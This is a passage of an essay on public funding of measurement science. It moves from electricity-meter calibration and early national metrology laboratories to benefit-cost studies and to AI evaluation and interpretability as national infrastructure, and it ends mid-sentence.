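# Public investment in AI measurement science as an instrument of national policy

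## Measurement science and the case for funding it as national infrastructure

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers the units for expressing quantities, the instruments that measure them, and the methods for comparing results between laboratories. Governments have funded it since the nineteenth century, largely because trade and industry need measurements that both buyer and seller will accept, such as the reading on an electricity meter. Since 2023, several governments have also funded AI measurement science, the study of methods for assessing the properties and effects of AI systems, and some officials now describe that work as a source of national advantage.

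### From the household meter to the national laboratory

An electricity meter measures energy in kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is an agreed unit, equal to the energy that a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. Meters can run fast or slow. To calibrate one, a technician passes the same current through it and through a better meter whose error is already known, then records the difference. When a manufacturer sends a high-grade meter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, the staff determine its error and return it unadjusted. The economist Link (1995) explained in *An Evaluation of the Economic Impacts* that an adjustment would erase the instrument's performance history.

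An old public NIST note on electricity bills describes how state utility commissions certify mass-produced meters against their own standard meters, which they send to NIST for periodic calibration. A short chain of comparisons connects the household meter to the national reference, a property metrologists call traceability. Under the definition NIST adopts from the field's international vocabulary, a result is traceable if one can relate it to a reference "through a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the measurement uncertainty, the stated range within which the measurer expects the true value to lie.

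Link's figures for the United States in the early 1990s show that accuracy requirements get stricter towards the top of the chain. The industry's metering code required meters in service to be accurate to within 2% on average. Manufacturers adjusted new meters to within 0.1%, because a buyer who tests only a sample might otherwise reject a good batch. That adjustment required a reference at NIST accurate to better than 0.01%. NIST's accuracy was 0.05% until 1986, when its own research improved it to 0.005%.

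That tenfold gain mattered because of how uncertainties combine. If the errors at different links are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual uncertainties. Suppose the steps between the national laboratory and the factory contribute 0.05%. If the reference is also uncertain by 0.05%, the factory's result is uncertain by √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07%, which is most of a 0.1% tolerance. With a reference at 0.005%, the total is barely above 0.05%, and any further improvement has to come from lower down the chain.

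The word "standard" has two meanings here. The reference meter at NIST is a measurement standard, a physical thing (in other fields it may be a number) against which people compare other things. The metering code, ANSI C12.1, is a documentary standard, an agreed written specification. Training slides in TESCO Metering's *Southeastern Meter School 2016 Standards Accuracy Precision and Traceability* (2016) reproduce the passage in the code that makes each utility responsible for the traceability of its watt-hour standard. One way a utility can establish traceability is to send a travelling standard meter to a national metrology institute for comparison. The code keeps each utility from choosing its own tolerance, but nobody could check compliance with it without the reference meter.

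### Who does what

A national metrology institute, such as NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, keeps a country's most accurate measurement standards, does research to improve them, and calibrates other people's instruments against them. NIST also supplies reference materials, reference data and test methods, which it does not require anyone to use.

Regulators make measurement standards compulsory. British law requires every domestic electricity meter used for billing to have a certificate of accuracy. *Electricity meter certification*, from the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), explains how the regulator appoints examiners to issue these certificates. The permitted error runs from +2.5% to −3.5%, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *Accuracy of the meter*. In the United States, the metering code is voluntary, and a utility may depart from it if its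 state commission allows.

A standards committee writes the text of a standard. NEMA's *ANSI C12.1-2014 Contents and Scope* (2014) lists utilities such as Duke Energy alongside the meter maker Elster Solutions as committee members, so those who must work to the specification help draft it. An accreditation body judges whether a laboratory is competent to do the tests it sells. One such body, the International Accreditation Service, uses the same definition of traceability as NIST in its calibration policy (IAS, 2020). Regulators rely on such judgements. According to OPSS's *Approved gas and electricity meters*, the British regulator may accept an accredited laboratory's report on a prototype as evidence of compliance before it approves the design.

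One organisation can do several of these jobs. NIST shares the secretariat of the metering committee with the electrical manufacturers' trade association, and it also accredits laboratories. It does not regulate electricity meters, which helps to explain why firms are willing to bring it their technical problems.

### Why the public pays

The watt-hour work at NIST cost $230,000 in 1994. Customers covered $150,000 of that in calibration fees, and Link counted the remaining $80,000, for research and equipment, as the public investment. This split reflects the difference between private and public goods. A calibration certificate benefits the firm that orders it, and NIST can refuse it to a firm that does not pay. The reference behind the certificates is closer to a public good, which many can use at once and which is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. Private firms tend to supply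 too little of such goods or to duplicate them. The three American makers of standard meters told Link that without NIST, each would have to reproduce the agency's measurement set-up. Economists call shared methods and data of this kind infratechnology.

Some of the benefit is a spillover, meaning that it goes to people who neither paid for it nor produced it. Link left several such groups out of his count, including the independent laboratories that test meters for smaller utilities. Spillovers also cross borders. American firms made about 2,000 standard meters in 1994 and sold about 30% of them abroad, so foreign buyers also received instruments whose accuracy depended on work funded by American taxpayers.

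### Evaluation and interpretability

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The most common kind, a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, an evaluator might run a model on several hundred mathematics problems and report the share it gets right. Physicists can define the watt-hour without mentioning any particular meter, but nobody has a comparable definition of mathematical reasoning. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman put this problem first in a list of open questions for NIST's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They wrote that evaluators often claim to have measured a general ability when they have measured accuracy on a set of problems. Such a test may lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what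 its users say it measures. They also criticised evaluators who omit error bars or stretch a result beyond the setting of the test.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A language model turns input into output through a long series of calculations, and anyone who has the model can inspect the intermediate values, called activations. Researchers cannot yet interpret these values reliably. If they could, they might learn why a model gave an answer, or how it would act in a situation that no test had covered. Keller and colleagues treated interpretability as a possible new kind of instrument, and asked how and when activations could give more reliable measurements than outputs alone.

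Both kinds of work can involve dangerous knowledge. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may produce results that would help an attacker. This gives governments a reason for securitization, which means treating an issue as a matter of national security that justifies secrecy or exceptional powers. The reason is sometimes good, but outsiders cannot use or check a method they cannot see, so a method kept secret is no longer a public good.

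### The American case for public funding

The link between measurement and competitiveness is older than AI. Congress gave NIST its present name in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, and the agency's mission includes promoting "industrial competitiveness" through measurement science. *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policy recommendations the White House published in July 2025, is the clearest extension of that link to AI.

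In its strongest form, the argument is that models and applications already exist in quantity and the bottleneck is slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations. Health care and other critical sectors hold back partly because they distrust the technology and lack clear standards for managing its risks. A hospital cannot sensibly buy a system whose reliability is unknown, and an army has even less reason to depend on one whose behaviour nobody can predict. The White House conceded that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". Rigorous evaluation would address the hospital's problem and interpretability would address the army's, but neither is ready. Many present evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", in the words of Keller and colleagues. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the president's science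 adviser, Michael Kratsios, called the measurement of models "still an open scientific question".

The argument for funding AI measurement with public money is the same as for the watt-hour. A sound way of testing models would benefit every developer and buyer, including those who contributed nothing, and a developer that grades its own product has an interest in the grade. So the state should pay, and the first to do so should see its firms adopt AI sooner, its standards spread abroad, and its security agencies learn more about other countries' systems. This case rests on the White House's premise that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and collect the economic and military rewards.

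Parts of the argument are open to doubt even without historical evidence. The White House named other obstacles besides distrust, including complex regulation, which better tests would not simplify. Better tests can also lower trust. A buyer who learns that a system fails one time in ten may rightly decline it, which reduces adoption even though the buyer is better off.

### Three readings of "competitive infrastructure"

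Competitive infrastructure here means shared public facilities or knowledge that a government funds to improve its country's economic or strategic position. The White House used "infrastructure" mainly for data centres, chip factories and power supply, and placed evaluation under both innovation and diplomacy and security. This placement suggests that measurement serves more than one purpose.

On the productivity reading, measurement science makes the home economy more efficient because firms waste less on systems that do not work and adopt useful ones sooner. The White House asked NIST to bring together experts in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. Evidence for this reading would be lower costs or higher output at home than there would have been without the public work. The gains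 at home count the same whether or not other countries also benefit.

The market reading is that a country whose tests other countries respect should find it easier to sell them AI systems, and that its firms should have less adapting to do if foreign rules follow its standards. The White House wanted to export "standards" along with hardware and models. NIST's testing centre now uses blunter wording on its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists one task as to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". SI here means super intelligence, which the federal government now uses in place of artificial intelligence, as *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported. NIST has renamed the centre to match. Testing the market reading would require evidence of what foreign buyers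 and regulators accepted, and whether the measurement work was the reason.

The rivalry reading concerns a country's position relative to particular states, above all China. On this reading, measurement matters because a government can use it to learn what its rivals' systems can do, where those systems are vulnerable, and which of its own are safe to use in defence. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" among the centre's focus areas, alongside the diffusion of AI at home and its adoption abroad, so all three readings appear on one slide. Evidence for the rivalry reading would be a widening gap between rivals, or a decision that went better because one side knew something the other did not.

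A policy that raises productivity may not help a country against a rival or win foreign buyers' trust. In a made-up example, a new test method costs a government 1 unit and, once public, is worth 10 to the country's own firms and 12 to a rival's. Publishing it is an excellent investment in productivity, with a net gain of 9, but a mistake as a move against the rival, which gains more. If the government keeps the method secret, its value might fall to 3 at home and to nothing for the rival. That would put the country ahead of its rival but cut its net gain to 2. Neither calculation covers whether a buyer in a third country would trust the method, though secrecy would hardly help.

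The electricity meter is a real case of the same separation. Link compared measured benefits of about $3.3 million a year with the $80,000 of public cost, which is evidence about American productivity. The comparison does not establish that foreign customers bought American standard meters because of NIST, and it has no bearing on rivalry. The metering code even suggests cooperation rather than rivalry. It requires the national institute that checks a utility's travelling standard to have signed an international arrangement in which such institutes recognise one another's calibrations. Trust in metering grew out of this mutual recognition, which covers any institute that has signed, whatever its country.

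The White House wanted the world to adopt American standards, and in the same paragraph it wanted to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". These aims conflict, because anyone can benefit from a worldwide standard without helping to fund it. A defender of the plan can fairly reply that a government can publish its methods while withholding particular test questions and results. NIST already does something similar through agreements with AI developers that provide for the confidential sharing of results. But the published and secret parts are then separate investments, and success in one should not be counted as success in the other.

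The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which audits progress up to 27 August 2026, credited the testing centre with a working evaluation function and several published assessments of Chinese models. It found no public record of how agencies use the centre's findings in procurement or other decisions, so a count of publications does not settle which reading is right either.

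## The first national measurement laboratories, 1875 to 1914

As early as the 1880s, the German industrialist Werner von Siemens used national rivalry as an argument to win a state measurement laboratory. Campaigners in Britain and the United States later cited that laboratory when asking for their own. The oldest institution of the period, however, was created by a treaty.

French scientists in the 1790s had set the metre at one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. By the 1870s scientists knew that this distance was slightly wrong and that instrument makers could improve on the original metal standards. International conferences in 1872 and 1873 gave up on a natural definition and chose a bar with engraved lines. NIST explains in its official history that an artificial metre stays valid only if countries agree on it, so somebody had to keep the bar and compare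 other bars with it.

Seventeen countries signed the Metre Convention on 20 May 1875, including France and Germany, whose war had ended four years earlier. The treaty set up the International Bureau of Weights and Measures at Sèvres, near Paris. The bureau's instrument makers took until 1889 to finish 30 metre bars and 40 kilogram weights. A committee chose one of each as the international prototype and distributed the rest among the countries that had contributed. The United States received two of each, and in 1893 its weights and measures office redefined the yard and the pound in terms of the metre and the kilogram.

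### Siemens and the Reichsanstalt

The Convention did not cover electricity, which became a large business in the 1880s. Germany was the first to address that gap, after a fifteen-year campaign in which advocates adapted their case to each potential funder. According to the anniversary history from PTB (2012), Germany's present metrology institute, a group of Berlin scientists, including the physicist Hermann Helmholtz and the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, asked the crown prince in 1872 for a public collection of precision instruments, mainly to benefit science and learning. The Prussian Academy of Sciences rejected the idea. Foerster then sent much the same text to the head of the Prussian land survey, with the emphasis shifted to surveying. He won over the chief of the general staff, but not the Prussian parliament.

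Siemens took up the cause with Helmholtz in 1883. His company built telegraph lines and laid undersea cables, and he thought German electrical firms urgently needed fundamental measurements that the imperial weights and measures office was not equipped to make. In a memorandum that June, quoted in Kind's *Der Genius Loci* (2014), the two men and their co-signatories argued that precision technology faced more and more problems that private firms could not profitably tackle, because the work was difficult and expensive and promised no immediate return. Link found American meter makers in much the same position a century later.

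Prussia was not persuaded, so in March 1884 Siemens turned to the imperial government. He offered half a million marks in land or money, and wrote that in the competitive struggle between peoples a country has "a decisive advantage" if it is first to open new paths and build industries on them. Wolfgang Buck writes in the PTB history that the emperor was receptive to such national arguments. Siemens was sincere about science and insisted that its progress should not depend on material interests, but he also headed an electrical company and was asking taxpayers to fund electrical standards.

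On 28 March 1887 the Reichstag approved the first funding for the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, the Imperial Physico-Technical Institution, and accepted Siemens's gift over Bavaria's objection. PTB gives the sum approved as 700,432 marks, while *The Imperial Physico-Technical Institution in Charlottenburg* (Carhart, 1900) gives 868,251 marks over three years. Henry Carhart, an American physicist, had spent several months of 1899 at the Reichsanstalt as a guest and had seen its accounts. The accounts listed the full cost of land, buildings and equipment as about 4 million marks, or $1 million, so Siemens's gift covered roughly an eighth.

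Helmholtz became the first president in 1888. A board of 24 people from government, science and industry reviewed his annual report, the budget and staff appointments. He led 65 employees, more than a dozen of them physicists, with an annual budget of 263,000 marks. By 1899 there were 87 employees and annual spending was about 334,000 marks, with about 40,000 recovered through fees.

The founders split the work between a physical division for research and a technical division for testing and for helping industry. In 1899 the technical division calibrated 18,777 thermometers and hundreds of electrical instruments. Carl Hering, president of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, visited in 1900 and estimated that three people worked on testing for every one in research.

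### From street lamps to Planck's law

The Reichsanstalt's best-known research began with an 1888 request from the German association of gas and water engineers for an accurate, internationally accepted standard for the brightness of lamps. Berlin was choosing between gas and electric street lighting, and it had to measure the light from each to compare their costs.

Finding a practical standard of light took about two years. The physicists Otto Lummer and Eugen Brodhun built a glass cube that let an observer match two light sources by eye with great accuracy. Their colleagues tested the Hefner lamp, which burns amyl acetate, and found that its light was consistent to within 1.5%. The lamp was an official standard in Germany, Austria and the Scandinavian countries from 1896 to 1941.

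The physicists wanted a better standard of light than a flame. In 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff had worked out that a black body, an object that absorbs all the radiation falling on it, must emit radiation that depends only on its temperature and the wavelength, whatever its shape or material. If somebody could build such an object and find the formula for its radiation, any laboratory could reproduce the same light by reaching the same temperature.

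In 1895 Lummer and Wilhelm Wien proposed using a heated cavity with a small hole. Light that enters the hole reflects off the walls until they absorb it, so the hole behaves almost exactly like a black body and emits the radiation Kirchhoff had described. Lummer and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had already developed an instrument that measured radiation by comparing its heating effect with that of an electric current. They later built an electrically heated cavity that reached about 1,600 °C.

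In 1896 Wien published a formula in which the intensity of radiation at wavelength λ and absolute temperature T is proportional to λ⁻⁵ × e^(−c/λT), where c is a constant. Physicists thought it was right until 1899, when Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim measured more infrared radiation than the formula predicted, with a gap that grew at longer wavelengths and higher temperatures. Heinrich Rubens and Kurlbaum confirmed the discrepancy at even longer wavelengths in 1900. On 7 October Rubens told Max Planck, a theorist at the University of Berlin, about the results, and that same day Planck found a formula that fitted all the data, with intensity proportional to λ⁻⁵ / (e^(c/λT) − 1).

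Planck's formula differs from Wien's only by the −1. At 1,600 °C the two differ by about three parts in a million for orange light, with a wavelength of 0.6 micrometres, so the correction was not needed for comparing street lamps. At longer wavelengths the difference is much larger. Wien's value is 28% too low at 6 micrometres and 65% too low at 18 micrometres. By 14 December Planck had derived his formula by assuming that radiation energy comes in discrete amounts, or quanta, and physicists usually date quantum theory from his lecture that day.

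A laboratory that did only paid testing would probably have stopped at the Hefner lamp. The industrial reason for going further was to get a better light standard, but that took much longer. Two American government physicists tried to build an absolute standard around 1911, and nobody succeeded until 1931. Meanwhile, physicists in every country could freely use Planck's law.

### The British and American laboratories

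Macdonald (2021), in *University physicists and the origins of the National Physical Laboratory, 1830–1900*, argues that Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) grew out of Kew Observatory, and that university physicists enlarged a national laboratory that more or less existed. Historians had traditionally credited NPL to university physicists who demanded a state-funded institution. Kew had tested scientific instruments for fees since the 1850s, and for much of that time amateurs who paid their own way ran it. University physicists came to dominate its committee only in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, when testing was already Kew's main job.

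The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) was founded to verify instruments, test materials and determine physical constants (Science Museum Group, *National Physical Laboratory*). The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, controlled it for its first 18 years. The Treasury's initial grant was £12,000, including £7,000 for buildings, and a minister told the Commons that the laboratory's council would decide how to spend it (Hansard, 1900). By 1901 NPL expected its building work to cost about £19,000 and had twice asked the Treasury for more money, £5,000 in all (National Physical Laboratory, 1901). A year later it had too few staff for the light measurements that electrical engineers wanted, but its committee decided to start them anyway, hoping that fees would eventually cover most of the cost (National Physical Laboratory, 1902).

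NPL's first director, Richard Glazebrook, argued in Popular Science Monthly that science and industry had to unite "if England is to retain her supremacy in trade and in manufacture". For evidence about Germany he quoted an unnamed American, whose words match a line in Carhart's paper: "Germany is rapidly moving toward industrial supremacy in Europe." Carhart had himself cited the British consul-general in Frankfurt for much the same view, and he gave Britain's new laboratory as a reason for America to build one. The British and American observers who seemed to agree independently were partly repeating the same opinion.

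American engineers had more direct evidence of need. Samuel Sheldon told the audience for Carhart's paper about two companies that made nearly the same thing. Each company's products varied by little more than a tenth of a percent, but one company's differed from the other's by about 2% because their standards were not based on the same unit. Electric light firms had agreed to sell a lamp as "2,000 candlepower" even though it gave 400 to 500 by British or German standards. American instrument makers regularly sent their products to Germany for recalibration, even those meant for sale at home. Arthur Kennelly, a Harvard professor, told Congress that the lack of recognised standards led to frequent and costly litigation in a $200 million industry.

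Lyman Gage, the Treasury secretary, sponsored the bill for an American laboratory. His adviser Samuel Stratton, a physicist from Chicago, drafted it and collected endorsements from scientific societies, railroads, steelmakers and electrical manufacturers. Gage's letter to Congress listed what other governments spent each year on such work: $116,000 in Germany, $62,100 in Britain, $46,000 in Austria and $17,500 in Russia. The American office of weights and measures had received $10,000. Hering telegraphed the House, "National humiliation not to have own standards." After hearing the telegram, a congressman who had objected to another federal bureau said he had changed his mind.

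Congress created the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in March 1901. Congress allowed $250,000 for a laboratory and $27,140 for salaries, after the Senate had struck out eight of the 21 proposed posts. The Bureau opened with 12 staff and had 22 a year later. Its duties were to keep and construct standards, compare and calibrate standards used by others, solve problems connected with standards, and determine physical constants and the properties of materials when nobody else could supply them accurately enough. It had no enforcement powers. Other public bodies used its services free, and private customers paid a fee. The bill's sponsor in the House had said fees would largely repay the cost, but they never did.

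According to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards*, Stratton, its first director, organised the Bureau on the Reichsanstalt's plan, using Carhart's report as a blueprint. Hering had advised starting with calibration and leaving research until later, but Stratton did both at once. He had written the clause about solving problems and read it as permission for almost any research. This broad reading also brought in so many requests from agencies and the public that the work sometimes became scattered.

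### Common units among rivals

While states were building competing laboratories, they were also agreeing on what those laboratories should measure. An international congress in Paris had adopted the ohm and the volt in 1881, but scientists still had to settle how to reproduce them. In 1892 the British Association's committee on electrical standards invited American, French and German physicists to sit as members at its Edinburgh meeting, where it adopted a column of mercury of specified dimensions as the standard of resistance. Any well-equipped laboratory could make such a column, and the Reichsanstalt checked its wire resistances against mercury every year.

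A congress in Chicago fixed values for the main electrical units in 1893. Germany sent Helmholtz, president of the Reichsanstalt, the laboratory that Siemens had promoted as an advantage over other nations. The United States wrote the units into law in 1894. Germany passed a law on electrical units in 1898, which made maintaining them the Reichsanstalt's first statutory duty. Another conference, in London in 1908, refined the definitions. Foerster held both national and international roles for even longer. He helped negotiate the Metre Convention, chaired its international committee from 1891 to 1920, and sat on the Reichsanstalt's board throughout.

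A unit of measurement is worth more to each user as others adopt it. A German firm that exported motors gained nothing from a private German volt that its foreign customers could not check. Firms competed over the quality of their instruments and machines, and a good laboratory nearby helped them improve both. Governments could therefore share the definition of the ohm and still try to measure it better than their neighbours. Today's mutual recognition of calibrations depends on a similar division between common units and national laboratories.

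German policy towards foreign customers followed the same logic. Carhart reported that the Reichsanstalt charged about a quarter of what a calibration cost and served foreign institutions generously. The Germans considered the extra foreign orders for German instruments a sufficient return. In AI policy terms, this was a market strategy that worked by helping outsiders. The Reichsanstalt even received a French delegation studying how it operated, and let Carhart stay for months and take home its floor plans.

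Rivalry over credit for inventions persisted. Hering noticed that the Reichsanstalt's staff preferred the American Edward Weston's standard cell to the older Clark cell, but always called Weston's the "cadmium cell". Carhart credited Weston with inventing manganin, an alloy used in standard resistances, but PTB credits two Reichsanstalt scientists working with a German metal company.

### Whether the laboratories made industry strong

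NIST's history repeats the campaigners' strongest claim about Germany, that the Reichsanstalt was the most successful of the European laboratories and that the country gained a world monopoly in aniline dyes in a single decade. Over a similar period, German makers of instruments and optical glass, with 13,600 workers in 760 firms, tripled their exports and openly credited the laboratory.

The dates do not fit the broad version of this claim well. German industrialisation had accelerated by the middle of the century, driven by railways, machine building and heavy industry, according to the company Siemens's (2008) introduction to its founder's memoirs. Just before 1914, the newer electrical and chemical industries still had much lower output and employment than the older ones. The Reichsanstalt's technical division, which dealt most with firms, worked in borrowed rooms until 1897. Dyes are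 a particularly poor example, since Carhart's summary of the chemistry done in 1899 covers the solubility of salts, platinum compounds and liquids for low-temperature thermometers, but not dyes. The United States almost doubled its exports of manufactured goods in the 1890s without a comparable laboratory.

Siemens believed that a country's industry could not lead the world unless its science did too. But his own career hardly depended on a state laboratory, since he discovered the principle of the self-exciting dynamo in 1866 and had built an international company long before the Reichsanstalt opened. Britain also complicates the argument that measurement laboratories strengthen industry, because Kew had tested instruments for decades and Glazebrook still feared industrial decline.

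More specific claims are better supported. A testing station at Ilmenau, controlled by the Reichsanstalt, certified about 350,000 thermometers in ten years, and makers of precision instruments plainly had a use for certificates that foreign buyers trusted. Carhart thought the Reichsanstalt's methods for measuring high temperatures had helped the porcelain industry. In 1900 Ernst Gumlich, one of its scientists, found that iron containing silicon wastes less energy as heat in electrical machines. Manufacturers adopted the material, and PTB ranks the discovery among the laboratory's main contributions to the economy. But Carhart admired the laboratory and PTB is its successor, and neither compared the results with what firms would have achieved on their own.

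David Cahan's *An Institute for an Empire*, the first scholarly study of the Reichsanstalt, treats it as an innovation in how a state organises science. It brought physicists, engineers, industry and government together and helped to begin the era of large-scale research. This view is easier to establish than Carhart's claim about industrial supremacy, and it fits the order of events. Electrical firms grew until inconsistent units were costing them money, then lobbied with their allies for a laboratory, which later helped some of them make better products. Its effects can be traced in instruments, lamps and transformers, but not in the German economy as a whole.

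## What public spending on measurement has returned

Historians can list how the early laboratories improved lamps and thermometers, but they cannot say what those improvements were worth. In 1958 the economist Zvi Griliches showed how to value public research, using hybrid corn as his case. Measurement laboratories later commissioned similar studies of their own work, and most found benefits many times larger than the cost. The multiple depends heavily on whose costs the economists counted and on what they assumed firms would have done without the laboratory.

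### Why firms spend too little on measurement

Gregory Tassey, an economist at NIST, developed the idea of infratechnology, which includes test methods. A firm that develops a better test method can use it in its own factory. The method is worth much more once suppliers and customers use it too, but by then the firm can hardly charge them all for it. Suppose a method costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of ten firms. It would be worth 40 to the industry, but a firm that paid for it alone would lose 6, so each firm waits for another to pay.

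Robertson and Swanepoel (2015) explained in *The economics of metrology*, a review for the Australian government that drew on the British economist Peter Swann, that this problem is worse for some kinds of measurement than for others. Research on a new measurement standard has a high fixed cost, but almost anyone can use the results at little extra cost. Building an instrument or taking a routine reading costs less and mainly benefits the person who does it. The case for public money is therefore strongest for research at the top of the calibration chain and weakest for everyday testing.

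Firms invest in measurement research. British spending on it was about £2 billion in 2017, and private firms carried out 87% of the work, according to *A Summary of the Evidence for the Economic Impact*, an NPL report by Qureshi, Olokesusi and King (2026). The theory allows for some private spending but predicts that it will be too low, especially on work that helps a firm's competitors.

Even if an industry pooled its money, two firms that agreed on a private standard would still need separate agreements with their other trading partners, and a buyer would have little reason to trust a laboratory that the seller owns. The American meter makers whom Link interviewed all remembered disputes with electricity companies that ended easily because the meters were traceable to NIST, which had no stake in the sale.

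### How economists calculate a return

Benefits often arrive years after the spending, so economists discount them. The US government's standard rate for judging public investments is 7% a year after inflation, which makes $107 next year equivalent to $100 today. If a project has benefits B and costs C in year t, and the discount rate is r, the main measures are:

- **Benefit-cost ratio:** the sum of B/(1 + r)^t over all years, divided by the sum of C/(1 + r)^t.
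- **Net present value:** the first of those sums minus the second.
- **Internal rate of return:** the discount rate at which the net present value is zero. Economists call it a social rate of return when they count the benefits and costs to everyone, not only to the investor.

For example, a laboratory might spend 100 now and produce benefits of 60 in each of the next two years. At a 7% discount rate, those benefits are worth about 56 and 52 today, or 108 in all. The benefit-cost ratio is 1.08, the net present value is about 8, and the rate of return is about 13%.

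Benefit-cost ratio and net benefit can rank projects differently. A $1 million project that returns $10 million has a ratio of 10 and a net benefit of $9 million. A $100 million project that returns $300 million has a ratio of 3 but a net benefit of $200 million.

The hardest choice is what to compare the project with. Griliches compared hybrid corn with farming without it. *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis* (Link and Scott 2012), a review for NIST, points out that seed companies might have developed hybrid corn without the government. It recommends a counterfactual method, which estimates how much industry would have spent trying to replace the public work and how much value it would have lost because the replacement was worse. The benefit is the sum of the two. If industry would have replaced the work completely, a benefit-to-cost ratio above 1 means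 only that the public laboratory did the job more cheaply.

### The electricity-meter study

Link used this approach for NIST's work on the watt-hour. He counted the equipment, time and disputes that an accepted reference saves. He did not count billing errors as a loss to the country, because the electricity company gains exactly what an overcharged customer loses.

| Benefit | Dollars a year | Source of the figure |
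|---|---|---|
| Makers of standard meters need no reference laboratory of their own | 600,000 | Estimates by the three makers |
| Lower uncertainty after 1986 | 70,000 | Estimates by the same makers |
| Makers of household meters spend less on disputes with electricity companies | 1,210,000 | Estimates by four of the five makers |
| Electricity companies spend less on those disputes | 1,210,000 | Link's assumption that they save as much as the makers |
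| Household complaints take less time | 186,000 | Survey of state regulators, plus assumptions about companies and customers |

Dividing the total of about $3.3 million by the public cost of $80,000 gives 41 to 1.

Some omissions make this ratio too low. Link left out the $750,000 of equipment that the three makers of standard meters would have needed to replace NIST. General Electric, the fifth maker of household meters, said it benefited but gave no figure, so he entered zero. He also put no value on the five to ten hours a week that NIST staff spent advising industry by telephone.

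Other choices make the ratio too high. Without the assumed saving for electricity companies, it is 26 to 1. If the $150,000 that customers paid in calibration fees also counts as a cost, it drops to 9 to 1. The $600,000 is based on the assumption that the makers of standard meters would otherwise duplicate NIST's set-up, but they typically sent NIST only about seven meters a year. Shipping those to a foreign national laboratory would probably have cost far less, provided that American customers accepted the certificates. Getting the certificates accepted was a real obstacle in 1994, but the mutual recognition arrangement of 1999 has made it smaller.

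The table also shows that NIST spent $60,000 a year on research to improve its calibrations, while the makers valued the resulting tenfold gain in accuracy at only $70,000 a year. Nearly all the measured benefit came from having a reference that both sides of a sale accepted. But Link asked only three firms about the gain, and better accuracy may have helped others further down the supply chain.

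He also reported a rate of return of 428%, which is based on the same evidence as the 41 to 1 ratio plus two further assumptions. He had no record of past costs, so he treated the $80,000 as a yearly financing charge of 9.75% on a lump sum of about $820,000. He also assumed that benefits would grow by 5.7% a year. The return is then 41 × 0.0975 × 1.057 + 0.057, or about 4.28.

### From 3 to 1 up to 5,400 to 1

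Link's result is not unusual for NIST. Robertson and Swanepoel reported 16 of the agency's impact studies from 2000 to 2011. The ratios ranged from 4:1 for building technology to 249:1 for computer security and averaged 47:1. Economists have also applied these methods to TREC, NIST's open tests of search software.

A few very large results can dominate such an average. Link and Scott reviewed 17 NIST studies, including some of those behind that average, and listed 20 ratios. The lowest was 3 to 1, for calibrating thermocouples (electronic temperature sensors), and the highest was 5,400 to 1, for research on injectable bone grafts. The mean is 324 to 1, but the median is about 16 to 1. Several of the high ratios are for work that has little to do with physical measurement, such as a data encryption standard (145 to 1) and a programme of quality-management criteria (207 to 1).

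Link and Scott warned against simply comparing the ratios, because some studies counted benefits at one stage of a supply chain and others at three. They found that the studies usually left out benefits nobody could quantify, which makes the totals conservative. But the samples were often tiny, and no study calculated a statistical confidence interval. The study of radioactive medicines had seven respondents, although these were all the American manufacturers in the programme.

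Some studies were also badly timed. Economists studied NIST's cholesterol standards so late that people had forgotten the details. The thermocouple study came too early to value the new international standard it was meant to assess, because American industry was still content with the old one. Robertson and Swanepoel described the general problem as lock-in, in which firms that have invested in one standard hesitate to change unless they are sure that others will too.

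Link and Scott advised waiting until a project's effects are visible. This is sensible for collecting data, but it tends to exclude projects that never had any effect. All 20 ratios are above 1, which would be remarkable in a random sample of research projects. Suppose that NIST had studied only the best tenth of its projects, that all projects cost the same, and that the other nine tenths returned nothing. The average return across all projects would then be 4.7 to 1 instead of 47 to 1, which is still good but no longer spectacular.

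The ratios are also much lower in studies that include private spending. In 2007 RTI International, a research organisation working for NIST, compared about $12 billion of spending on measurement in the semiconductor industry, including the industry's own, with $51 billion of savings, a ratio of roughly 4 to 1. A 2002 study of the European Union, which Robertson and Swanepoel cite, put the ratio for measurement as a whole at nearly 3 to 1.

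Some economists have looked for effects in national statistics. In the studies that Robertson and Swanepoel collected, a 1% increase in a country's stock of standards was associated with a rise of 0.1% to 0.17% in total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. One British study attributed 28.4% of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) between 1921 and 2013 to standards. These findings are based mostly on counts of documentary standards, so they are weak evidence about laboratories. Economies that grow and adopt new technology also have more reason to write standards, so it is hard to tell from a correlation how much of the growth the standards caused.

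### The British model, step by step

NPL's latest estimate tries to cover a whole national programme, which avoids having to pick projects. In *The Economic Impact of the National Measurement System Programme*, Nayak, Dias and King (2026) modelled the public money that goes to NPL and its partner laboratories. The programme cost about £80 million a year in the period their data cover and now costs about £100 million, mainly because of inflation. All three economists work at NPL, the programme paid for the report, and the model supported NPL's bid in the government's 2025 spending review. But they published a spreadsheet with all the formulas, so others can change the assumptions.

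The larger part of the benefit comes from calibration. More than 74,000 British businesses receive calibrations traceable to the programme's laboratories, and many use their instruments to check whether products meet a specification. Nayak and colleagues asked what would happen if the laboratories closed and customers had to go abroad, for example to the Dutch national institute:

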